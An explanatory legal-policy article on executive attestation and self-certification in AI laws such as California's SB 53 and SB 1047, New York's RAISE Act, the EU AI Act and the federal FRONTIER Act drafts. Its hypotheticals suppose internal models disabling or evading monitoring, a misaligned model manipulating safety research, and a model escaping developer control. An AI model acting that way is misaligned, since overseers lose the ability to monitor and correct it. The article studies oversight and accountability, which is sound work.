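# Self-certification and officer attestation as enforcement of AI developer obligations

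## What self-certification and officer attestation are

Self-certification is a company's own formal statement, to a regulator or to the public, that it meets a rule, with no outside confirmation. An officer attestation is such a statement signed by a named executive, who may be personally liable for a falsehood in it. Governments use both when they cannot easily watch the conduct they regulate. Taxpayers sign their returns under penalty of perjury, and since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports. In AI policy, both matter most for rules about what a developer does with its own models internally.

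Suppose a developer in California has trained a powerful model but not released it, and its engineers use the model every day to write code and run experiments. Every three months, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The latest summary reports no serious risk. The officials who read it cannot try the model or look through the engineers' logs, and the public cannot read the summary because state law exempts it from public-records requests. California's SB 53 requires the company to file these summaries. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025).

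### Internal use and the regulator's position

Internal use means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits this to systems available exclusively within the organization that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that helps with AI research, evaluations, training data or core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition seems more useful for assessing risk, since releasing a model does not end its access to company systems.

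That access can be considerable. Unlike public chatbots, the internal models that Kwon and Casper describe can change experimental code and launch training runs, and "helpful-only" versions comply with any request.

Regulators can also learn about a publicly sold model without the company's help, through user complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage, but internal use produces none of these. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of visibility with the oversight of nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and of drug trials, where companies hand over detailed protocols and results before and during testing. California officials receive a summary, but the company need not attach the test data behind it, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what the summary must contain.

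Sources disagree about how much the state can check. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, while Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in it for verifying the summaries. On internal use, the text of the law supports Kwon and Casper. It provides a confidential channel for the summaries, penalizes false ones and protects employees who report violations, but it contains no power to inspect a model or demand the records on which a summary is based. For now, the regulator largely relies on the company's word, but this may change. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations, not yet law, for mandatory independent verification during training and development as well as deployment.

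Some of what a developer attests to concerns its frontier AI framework, a protocol it writes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident might be a biological attack that the model helped to plan, or the model's escape from its developer's control. A framework describes which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what it does about them, and how it reviews the risk before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. A company can therefore claim that the risk is low and, separately, that it followed its own procedure, and either claim can be false while the other is true.

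### Scienter, materiality and good faith

Whether anyone pays for a false statement depends largely on three legal concepts.

Scienter is the state of mind that an enforcer must prove, such as knowledge that the statement was false. Suppose an executive signs a statement that the company's model has never disabled its monitoring. The executive has scienter if they read a report the day before that it did, but not if their staff hid the report from them. The required state of mind varies by law. The federal perjury statute (*Perjury generally* in the U.S. Code) makes it a crime to willfully sign as true a material matter that one does not believe. California's perjury statute, Penal Code section 118, covers a person who willfully states as true what he or she knows to be false, and section 126 sets the sentence.

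Materiality is the requirement that a falsehood matter to the decision of the person relying on it. A wrong date for a staff meeting in a summary is immaterial, but reporting a failed containment test as a success is almost certainly material. Under the federal test in the Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual*, the statement must have had a natural tendency to influence the body it addressed, or have been capable of influencing it. The official need not have believed the statement or even read it, so a lie in a company report can be material even if the agency never opens the report.

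A good-faith exception protects statements that the speaker made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer carefully tests its monitoring, reports that it works, and discovers a subtle flaw in the tests a year later, the exception covers the report. If an honest executive makes the same report without ever looking at the test results, the statement is made in good faith but is quite possibly unreasonable, in which case the exception doesn't cover it.

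### The ladder of commitment

A company's statement can commit it to very little or expose an individual to prison. The table below lists four forms, from the weakest commitment to the most formal. For a named officer, it uses the general federal law on false statements, because a signature has no fixed legal effect of its own.

| Form of statement | Who is liable | For what state of mind | Sanction | Source |
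|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned company report | Nobody, for the falsehood as such | None specified | None specific to the report | – |
| Report with a company fine for falsehood (SB 53) | The company | No proof of knowledge needed; good-faith, reasonable statements exempt | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | AGORA |
| Statement signed by a named officer (federal matter) | The officer, and potentially the company | Knowing and willful | Up to five years in prison; maximum fine of at least $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company | Justice Department |
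| Statement signed under penalty of perjury | The person who signs | Federal: willful, without belief in its truth. California: willful, with knowledge that it is false | Federal: up to five years in prison. California: two, three or four years | U.S. Code; California Penal Code |

Frontier AI frameworks began as unsigned reports that no law required. In SB 53's opening findings, California's legislators credited the major developers with publishing them voluntarily, but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. General laws against fraud and deceptive trade practices apply to voluntary reports, but an enforcer has to show that a false statement in a report violates a law written for other purposes.

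Fining the company penalizes the false statement itself. The enforcer also doesn't have to prove what any particular employee knew, which is an advantage when many people in a large organization contribute to one document. But shareholders bear the cost instead of the individuals responsible, and a company with billions in revenue may tolerate a million-dollar fine.

An officer's signature shifts attention from the company to a person, but a law has to attach a penalty to it. SB 53 does not require an officer's signature. Even without a special penalty, a signature is evidence of who made the statement, which a prosecutor would otherwise have to work out first. The prosecutor must still establish what the signer knew, which is harder.

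The U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (2023) allows a written declaration under penalty of perjury to replace a sworn one in most settings, so an executive can commit perjury without taking an oath. The general rule in federal perjury cases is that one witness's uncorroborated word cannot establish the falsehood, and section 118(b) of the California Penal Code imposes a similar limit. The Justice Department notes that a single witness can be enough in an ordinary false-statement case. The federal maximum is five years in prison for either offense, so replacing a plain signature with a declaration under penalty of perjury adds little to the threat in a federal filing and makes the case harder to prove. In a state filing it may add a good deal, because the federal false-statements law may not apply there.

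### The federal false-statements statute

That law is section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, usually cited as 18 U.S.C. 1001. It is the general offense of lying to the federal government, and it covers oral and written statements, sworn or unsworn, whether or not any rule required the person to make them. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors must prove five elements beyond a reasonable doubt:

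1. The defendant made a statement, or made or used a document.
2. The statement or document was false or fraudulent.
3. It was material.
4. The defendant acted knowingly and willfully.
5. The statement pertained to an activity within the jurisdiction of the federal agency that it addressed.

Federal appeals courts disagree about what "willfully" means. Some require only that the speaker deliberately made a statement they knew was false. The Justice Department tells its prosecutors to meet a stricter standard and prove that the defendant knew, in a general sense, that the conduct was unlawful. Several courts accept willful blindness in place of knowledge, so an executive who deliberately avoids learning the facts can still be convicted. Concealment is harder to prove than a false statement because the government must also show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the hidden fact.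 The maximum prison term is five years in ordinary cases, and a court can raise the fine to twice the gain or loss from the offense.

The fifth element is the obstacle for a report that goes only to a state office. In *United States v. Facchini* (1989), several people had lied to Oregon's employment office to obtain unemployment benefits. The full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, reversed the convictions of those who had received only Oregon's money but upheld the convictions of four people who had drawn federal benefits. Judge Pregerson reasoned that a statement had to relate directly to an authorized function of a federal agency, and that the federal government's access to the information was not enough. The Secretary of Labor had no authority to act on an individual's false claim to the state.

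On that reasoning, a false summary of internal AI use may well fall outside section 1001. A California office receives the summary under SB 53, a state law that gives no federal agency a role in reviewing it. SB 53 does allow state officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that clause does not mention these summaries.

The point is unsettled because other courts have read the statute more broadly. In a 1990 Georgia case, summarized in LexPlug's *United States v. Dennis D. Herring*, the Eleventh Circuit held that the statute covered a lie to a state agency because federal funds paid the agency's administrative costs. Federal lawyers acknowledged in a Justice Department brief that *Facchini* had concerned "a similar transaction." A prosecutor in California would have to find a comparable federal connection and persuade a court bound by *Facchini*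 that it sufficed. Prosecution would be much simpler if the company sent the same summary to a federal agency with power to act on it, which is the first ground for jurisdiction in the Justice Department's *Jurisdictional Requirements Satisfied*.

### Truthful signers and informed signers

Liability for false statements is aimed at lying, but an attestation can also be wrong because the signer did not know the facts. The threat of prison gives executives a reason to report what they believe, but whether they have good grounds for those beliefs depends on what the company measures and whether bad news reaches them.

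The gap is likely to be wide at an AI developer. The chief executive does not run the safety tests and relies on what staff report, perhaps in sub-certifications, which are signed statements from lower-level managers. The staff may in turn rely on the model. Charnock and colleagues list evaluations and safety research among the tasks developers give internal models, and they warn that a misaligned model could manipulate safety-relevant research. The executive could then receive a false assurance without any person having lied.

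The law's treatment of such a signer depends on the scienter requirement. If the enforcer must prove knowledge, ignorance is a defense, and an executive has some incentive not to ask questions, until the point where a court would call this willful blindness. A reasonableness test gives the executive an incentive to ask, since failing to do so may itself be unreasonable.

California's perjury law goes further than most knowledge standards, because section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood. In *People v. Bass*, Justice Fourt (1959) applied the rule to a man who, while on trial for possessing narcotics, had testified that a particular doctor gave him a prescription. The doctor had never met him. The man argued that he had been drunk and had relied on what the prescription form said. The court upheld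 his perjury conviction, finding that he had at least spoken recklessly about something he did not know to be true, and distinguished this from an honest mistake or a justified belief.

Under this rule, an executive who declared under penalty of perjury that an internal model posed no catastrophic risk would risk liability if they had no assessment to rely on, but probably not if they had relied on a competent assessment that later proved wrong. The rule applies only to unqualified statements, so a cautious lawyer would advise adding "to the best of my knowledge," which protects the signer but leaves the regulator to find out how much the signer knew.

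## What AI laws and bills require developers to state, and who answers for it

In 2024 California's legislature considered requiring the most formal of these statements, a declaration by a named executive under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. SB 53, enacted a year later, requires regular reports but no executive's signature.

### SB 1047 and the sworn certificate

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Its June 5 draft required developers of these models to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety duties. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign the certificate, which went to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The division would publish a summary of its findings.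 A developer could avoid this certificate if it had reasonable assurance that its model lacked hazardous capabilities, but it had to claim that exemption under penalty of perjury too.

The signing officer would have sworn to both facts and judgments. The company's ability to shut its model down promptly is a fact that engineers can test. But the bill also barred a developer from starting to train a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained that a person, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Competent people could disagree about whether such a risk remained. The certificate also had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail even if everyone followed it. California's perjury rule on unqualified statements would have applied to the judgments as well as the facts.

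The California Legislature's draft of April 8 required a senior officer to sign the annual certificate, but not under penalty of perjury. The perjury clause applied to another filing, in which a developer explained before training why it had concluded that a model would be safe. The draft did not specify who should sign that filing. By June 5, legislators had extended the perjury clause to the annual certificate and relaxed the underlying standard. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model was hazardous, a developer needed only "reasonable assurance," which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

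Most of the duties began before training, so the certificate also covered models that the company never released. The company could also face a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. Since every covered model cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalties were at least $10 million and $30 million.

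In August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the perjury clause after a public dispute over whether the bill could send startup founders to jail. The final bill still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance to the attorney general, describing how that officer had verified compliance and what materials they had reviewed. This arguably dealt with uninformed signers better than the perjury clause, because an officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or tell a lie that was easy to check.

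Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward* says the veto was widely seen as a way to protect OpenAI. Neither explanation has much to do with the officer's signature, so the veto isn't good evidence that requiring one was unacceptable.

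### SB 53

SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a frontier AI framework and to send the state the summaries of internal-use risk described earlier. A company can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one if it notifies Cal OES in writing. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. Without these provisions, a company could avoid reporting this risk by not assessing it, because the reporting duty is to summarize "any assessment" of the risk.

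The ban on falsehoods has two parts:

- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about whether it is following its framework.

Neither part is limited to a particular document, so a false claim is covered whether it appears in a confidential summary or a blog post. The good-faith exception applies to both parts.

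Legislators weakened these provisions before passing them. According to a California Assembly analysis, the amendments added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with the confidential summaries. The last change probably reduces the chance that someone discovers and proves a falsehood. An engineer who knows that a model disabled its monitoring could recognize a false account of it in a public report, but may never see a confidential summary.

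Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Cal OES, which receives the summaries, cannot impose a fine, so an official who notices something suspicious has to persuade the attorney general's office to pursue it. If a company repeated a false statement in four quarterly summaries, the state could presumably claim four violations and seek up to $4 million.

The first part of the ban applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about catastrophic risk would therefore break the law without facing its fine.

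The law sets no personal penalty for an executive who approves a false summary. The company alone answers for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was softened in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act follows SB 53 closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to file a required report or for making a false statement. As in California, the company pays the penalty, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty for repeat violations improves on California's flat cap, since these reports recur and a company that has lied once will soon have to decide whether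 to lie again.

Illinois followed in 2026, when its legislators passed Senate Bill 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the bill as an effort to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the enacted Illinois law with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

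### The European Union

The EU "scrambled" to adapt its AI Act to general-purpose models late in the drafting, after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The resulting rules rely less than California's on routine statements and more on the regulator's power to ask questions. The European Commission can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

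For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Negligence is also easier to prove than knowledge, and the word "incomplete" covers a company that answers truthfully but leaves out the worst result. The company again pays the fine, not the executive who approved the answer.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds routine reporting for companies that sign its safety and security chapter. They agree to give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognized way to show compliance with the act. It commits a company to a set of practices, but it does not make any executive vouch for the truth of later reports.

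The EU rules are weak on internal use because the act's duties for general-purpose models generally apply only once a provider places a model on the EU market. The code calls for some account of how a marketed model has been used inside the company, including in developing other models. But a model that a developer trains and uses only in its own American offices may fall outside the EU rules altogether.

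### The July 2026 FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), sponsors including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Much of the bill resembles SB 53. Large developers would still have to summarize catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, but they would send the summary to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of a state office. The bill defines large developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

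The bill's ban on false statements is much narrower than California's. It applies only to the transparency report that a developer publishes when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It doesn't cover the quarterly summaries or the confidential reports that developers would file about safety incidents. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never requires a transparency report.

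The federal and California rules also require different states of mind. A federal enforcer would have to show that the company knew its statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression. California can fine a company for unreasonably making a false statement, even if nobody knew it was false. The federal ban does not require the statement to be material, so in principle it covers knowingly misstating which languages a model supports. Its good-faith exception is worded like California's but has little effect, because a company can rarely claim good faith for a statement it knows is inaccurate.

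Suppose a developer states in its quarterly summary that no internal model has evaded monitoring, although its security team has logged three cases. The government might respond in three ways.

The first is the bill's general penalty. A developer that violates any part of the reporting section faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. That section includes the duty to send summaries. Government lawyers could argue that a false summary is not a summary of the assessment, and that the company therefore failed to send one. This argument would work well if the assessment never took place, but less well if the company misreported one finding of a real assessment. The company could respond that the bill expressly penalizes false information in three other filings: the transparency report, the developer's registration statement and a report that the largest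 developers file after an outside review. Courts often infer from such a pattern that the omission was deliberate.

A company could also be penalized indirectly, through the report it files after an outside review. A licensed verification organization would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would do so at least every six months and would cover their internal use of AI. Each company would then report the main findings to the Under Secretary, and would be liable for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report even if it did not know of the error. If the three logged cases came up in the assessment and the company left them out of its report, it could be fined up to $1 million a day, though the false quarterly summary itself would still carry no penalty.

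The third route is section 1001, the general federal law on false statements. The bill doesn't mention it, but it can apply anyway. Unlike the Oregon employment office in *Facchini*, the Under Secretary is a federal official, and the bill would require the Under Secretary to review every summary. The falsehood would very likely also be material, because a report of three evasions could influence the Secretary of Commerce's decision on whether to suspend a model's internal use. The bill would let the Secretary do so, after consulting the Under Secretary, if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

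An executive who knew about the three cases and approved the summary anyway could therefore go to prison, although the lack of a signature would make it harder for prosecutors to show who was responsible for the statement. If the security team's log never reached anyone who worked on the summary, there would probably be no crime, and there might be no civil violation either.

Under SB 53, California can fine a company for a careless false statement about internal use, but a deliberate one may fall outside the main federal criminal statute. The July bill would bring deliberate false statements under that statute but leave careless ones with no clear penalty. Careless ones may well be more common at a company where executives depend on information from staff and models.

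Leaving the three cases out of the summary would be harder still to prosecute. Prosecutors relying on concealment would need a legal duty to disclose the cases, and the bill doesn't list what a summary must contain. The duty to report incidents might supply one. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists among critical safety incidents a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a designed evaluation and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would have 72 hours to report such an incident, but it could argue that the three cases did not increase the risk enough to count.

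### Who signs and who can go to prison under the July bill

The July bill would require certifications from two people, neither of whom works for the developer. An auditor would certify the results of an annual compliance audit, and the verification organization's lead partner would certify that the organization's report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer would have to name a contact person, but only to receive inquiries.

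Under the bill, a person who willfully violates an emergency order, or willfully directs someone else to do so, faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. An executive who kept a suspended model running could be convicted under this clause, but prosecutors would have to use section 1001 instead against an executive who lied to prevent the suspension.

Congress could close most of these gaps by adding a few words that extend the false-statement clause to the confidential reports. The Under Secretary might be able to require a signature without new legislation, because the bill would allow rules on the "formats, and procedures" for required reports, and a signature line is arguably part of a format. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, so a company might challenge the requirement in court. If the requirement survived, section 1001 would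 already supply the penalty, and prosecutors would know whose knowledge they had to prove.

### Federal preemption

A federal law could also remove the state penalties. The July bill would bar states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in certain areas, including disclosures to "any State" about catastrophic risk. SB 53's summaries appear to fit that description. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal summaries and sue under the federal act, but they would have to rely on its narrower false-statement clause. States would keep their generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. Under the bill, regulators would probably find it hard to fine a company for a careless false statement about internal use.

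An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, raised the same problem. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the draft could preempt the three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading is the safer assumption for anyone relying on the state penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, and describes the 2026 draft's preemption as narrower than that moratorium.

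### The bills of December 2026

Support for preemption had weakened by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three current proposals and finds that none would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers who tests the models and who can stop them, but doesn't mention officer signatures or personal penalties for false reports.

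Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verification organizations. Obernolte, who co-led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Licensing changes a company's incentives to tell the truth, because the company needs approval from the official who reads its statements. A falsehood in an application would almost certainly be material under section 1001, since the regulator would be deciding whether to approve the release. But the approval that Hashim and colleagues describe applies only to release, so this pressure is weaker for a model the company does not plan to release.

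The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, relies least on what companies report. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations and rules under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise." If evaluators could test internal models themselves, false statements about those models would be less useful to companies and easier to expose. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and oversight would have to rely on companies' own reports until then.

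Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted its own bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, nearly the same thresholds as SB 53, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model.

These proposals would all give a federal department a larger role in overseeing frontier models. If a proposal requires a company to report to that department, section 1001 would probably apply to the report, whether or not the sponsors considered false statements.

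### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six AI executives signed an accord in person at the White House that reportedly includes no penalty.

A report about last quarter is true or false when an executive signs it. An accord is a commitment about future conduct, which is harder to treat as a lie because a prosecutor would have to show that the executive never intended to keep it. Breaking the commitment later would embarrass the signer but would not by itself make the original statement false.

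### The provisions compared

The table covers the measures whose reporting and penalty terms are settled enough to compare. "None" in the signer column means the measure does not require a named officer of the developer to sign.

| Instrument | Statement required | Signer | State of mind | Maximum sanction | Internal use covered? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Annual certificate of compliance | Chief technology officer or more senior officer | Willful, with knowledge of falsity; unqualified claims made without knowledge also count | Four years in prison for the signer; separate civil penalties for the company | Yes | Perjury clause removed in August 2024; bill vetoed that September |
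| SB 53 | Quarterly internal-use summary; public framework and reports | None | No proof of knowledge needed; good-faith, reasonable statements exempt | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Yes | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Reports similar to those under SB 53 | None | Similar to SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, following SB 53 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
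| EU AI Act | Answers to the Commission's requests for information | None | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly; duties generally begin when a model enters the EU market | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: transparency report | Public report when a model is deployed | None | Knowledge; good-faith exception | $1 million per violation, counted daily | No, if the model is never deployed | Introduced; revised version since proposed |
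| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: internal-use summary | Quarterly summary to the Commerce Department | None | No specific clause; knowing and willful under section 1001 | Five years in prison under section 1001 | Yes | Introduced; revised version since proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: report after outside review | Summary of the reviewer's findings, from the largest developers | None for the developer; the reviewer signs its own opinion | None specified; the error must be material | $1 million per violation, counted daily | Yes | Introduced; revised version since proposed |

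## The case that personal liability makes self-reports credible

No AI law in the comparison above requires an executive to sign the developer's reports, and when a report is false, the company pays the penalty. Supporters of officer attestation want executives to sign the reports and be personally liable if they are false. They argue that a fine on the company rarely hurts the people who approved the falsehood, and that those people would take more care if they could lose their careers or go to prison. Having to sign would also give honest executives a reason to find out whether a report is true.

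### Who makes the argument

Most defenders of this argument write about securities and corporate law. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' reports and vouch for the internal controls behind them. Section 906 requires another certification, with criminal penalties for knowing or willful violations. A law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argues on efficiency grounds for also punishing executives who certify recklessly.

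*Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, by Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, compares Sarbanes-Oxley with the earlier Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. After wrongdoing at Lockheed and other companies in the 1970s, Congress required companies to keep accurate records and maintain accounting controls. After Enron, it also made chief executives personally accountable. However, Fairfax's *Form over Substance?* (2002) warned almost immediately that the new requirement might be merely symbolic.

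The closest AI counterpart to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a proposal in the preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), which likens AI developers to the companies whose accounting scandals led to the act. It argues that in both cases the company knows far more than outsiders do and reports on itself without an outside check. The proposal would copy the act's personal certification, but also its independent audits, oversight body and internal controls, so even it doesn't rely on a signature alone.

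Other AI proposals come close to this idea without adopting it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, argues that executives should be personally liable too, because lawsuits over AI will take years and end in fines too small to matter to the companies. But the liability it proposes is for harm, so it begins only after someone is hurt. A false attestation can be punished before then, which is a considerable advantage when the harm could be catastrophic.

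The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, wants strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if nobody could show it had been negligent. The group argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see" inside a developer's labs. A prosecutor trying to show what an executive knew would face the same difficulty.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) is a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. It models its quarterly filings on the reports that public companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and each developer would have to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. But the blueprint doesn't require that officer to sign the filings, and the penalties it describes for knowingly making false statements apply to the developer, not to an individual. *The case for mandatory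 pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal on an AI safety forum, explicitly favors independent audits over self-certification.

Executives can already face legal action for what they tell investors about AI. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns directors not to be complacent about hype, and notes that the SEC has charged investment advisers who misled investors about their use of new technologies. But the rules against misleading investors protect people who buy securities. Investors never see a confidential summary sent to Cal OES, so they would find it hard to argue that the summary misled them.

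### What a signature could change inside a company

Personal liability places the sanction on an individual instead of on shareholders. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The executive who approved a false report may have left before anyone discovers it, in which case the fine costs them nothing. Under criminal liability, the executive could still be prosecuted after leaving, and although a company can often pay an executive's legal bills, it can't serve the prison sentence for them.

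Requiring an executive to sign should also help information reach senior management. In the earlier example, a security team had logged three cases of internal models evading monitoring, but the company's summary reported none. If nobody has to sign, the lawyers who draft the summary may never see the log. An executive who has to sign has good reason to demand a sub-certification from the head of security, who must then disclose the three cases or personally sign a false statement.

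Compliance Week reports that Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require sub-certifications, but that many public companies introduced them anyway, partly to let their chief executives "breathe a little easier."

American securities rules don't rely only on executives' fear of liability. According to GAO's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, a review by Congress's audit office, companies must also maintain and regularly evaluate controls that record, process and summarize the information their reports require. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) shows that the agency had proposed both signatures and internal procedures in June 2002, about six weeks before the act became law. An AI law that copied only the signature requirement would lack those internal procedures.

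Sub-certifications can also blur responsibility. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies preparing their first certifications, warns that final responsibility may fall on someone junior, or that nobody will know who has it. A chief executive who has collected 30 signed forms may feel less need to ask questions.

Signing also makes it harder for an executive to plead ignorance. Executives who didn't sign a report can say that it came from another department, but those who certified that they reviewed it can't use that excuse without admitting that the certificate was false.

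Executives' certifications have helped less in court than one might expect. CCBJ's *S-Ox not revolutionizing officer and director liability yet* describes three cases in which investors sued over misleading disclosures. In the Watchguard and InVision cases, the certifications weren't enough to show intentional wrongdoing. The judge in the Lattice Semiconductor case did accept them as evidence of scienter, but those investors also had several other compelling facts suggesting that the executives knew the truth. An AI developer's chief executive would probably be in a similar position. The signature would make the case much stronger if investigators also found an email telling the executive about the three evasions, but without such an email it might not help them much.

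Finally, personal liability gives subordinates who have to sign a report a reason to refuse if it is misleading. An engineer who stays quiet while others write such a report takes little personal risk. If a manager asks the same engineer to certify it, the engineer has to either sign or refuse, and can refuse on legal grounds without accusing anyone of lying. The refusal also gives the chief executive useful information.

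But a sub-certification may have the opposite effect on colleagues who aren't asked to sign. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants considered a superior who had committed fraud. They were less inclined to report it if the superior had signed a sub-certification stating that there was no fraud, partly because they felt less personally responsible for doing so. The experiment measured intentions, and real employees may act differently, but it suggests that a developer should collect signatures from the people who handle the logs as well as from their managers.

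### When a false report pays

All of this depends on whether the threat is large enough. A false report pays unless the detection probability times the sanction exceeds the gain. The condition for deterrence is therefore:

p × s > g

Here p is the detection probability (the chance that an enforcer discovers and proves the falsehood), s is the sanction, and g is the gain from lying.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million from a false report because a true one would delay a product. If the maximum fine is $1 million per false report, the company comes out $49 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. If it took four false quarterly summaries to get the same gain, the fines would total $4 million and the company would still be $46 million ahead.

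The officer who approves the report weighs a different gain and penalty than the company does. Suppose the officer would gain $2 million from a false report, through a bonus and a higher share price, and would pay $20 million to avoid the sanction, counting prison, lost earnings and disgrace. Lying stops being worthwhile for the officer once the probability of detection exceeds 10%, since 10% of $20 million is $2 million, so a threat that the company could ignore can deter the person who decides what to report.

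But proving that the report was false doesn't prove that the officer knew it was. If prosecutors can prove knowledge in only 30% of detected cases, the expected sanction falls to 30% of its former value, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises to about 33%. The practical case for punishing recklessness is that it may be easier to prove. If prosecutors could prove it in 60% of detected cases, the detection probability needed would fall to about 17%.

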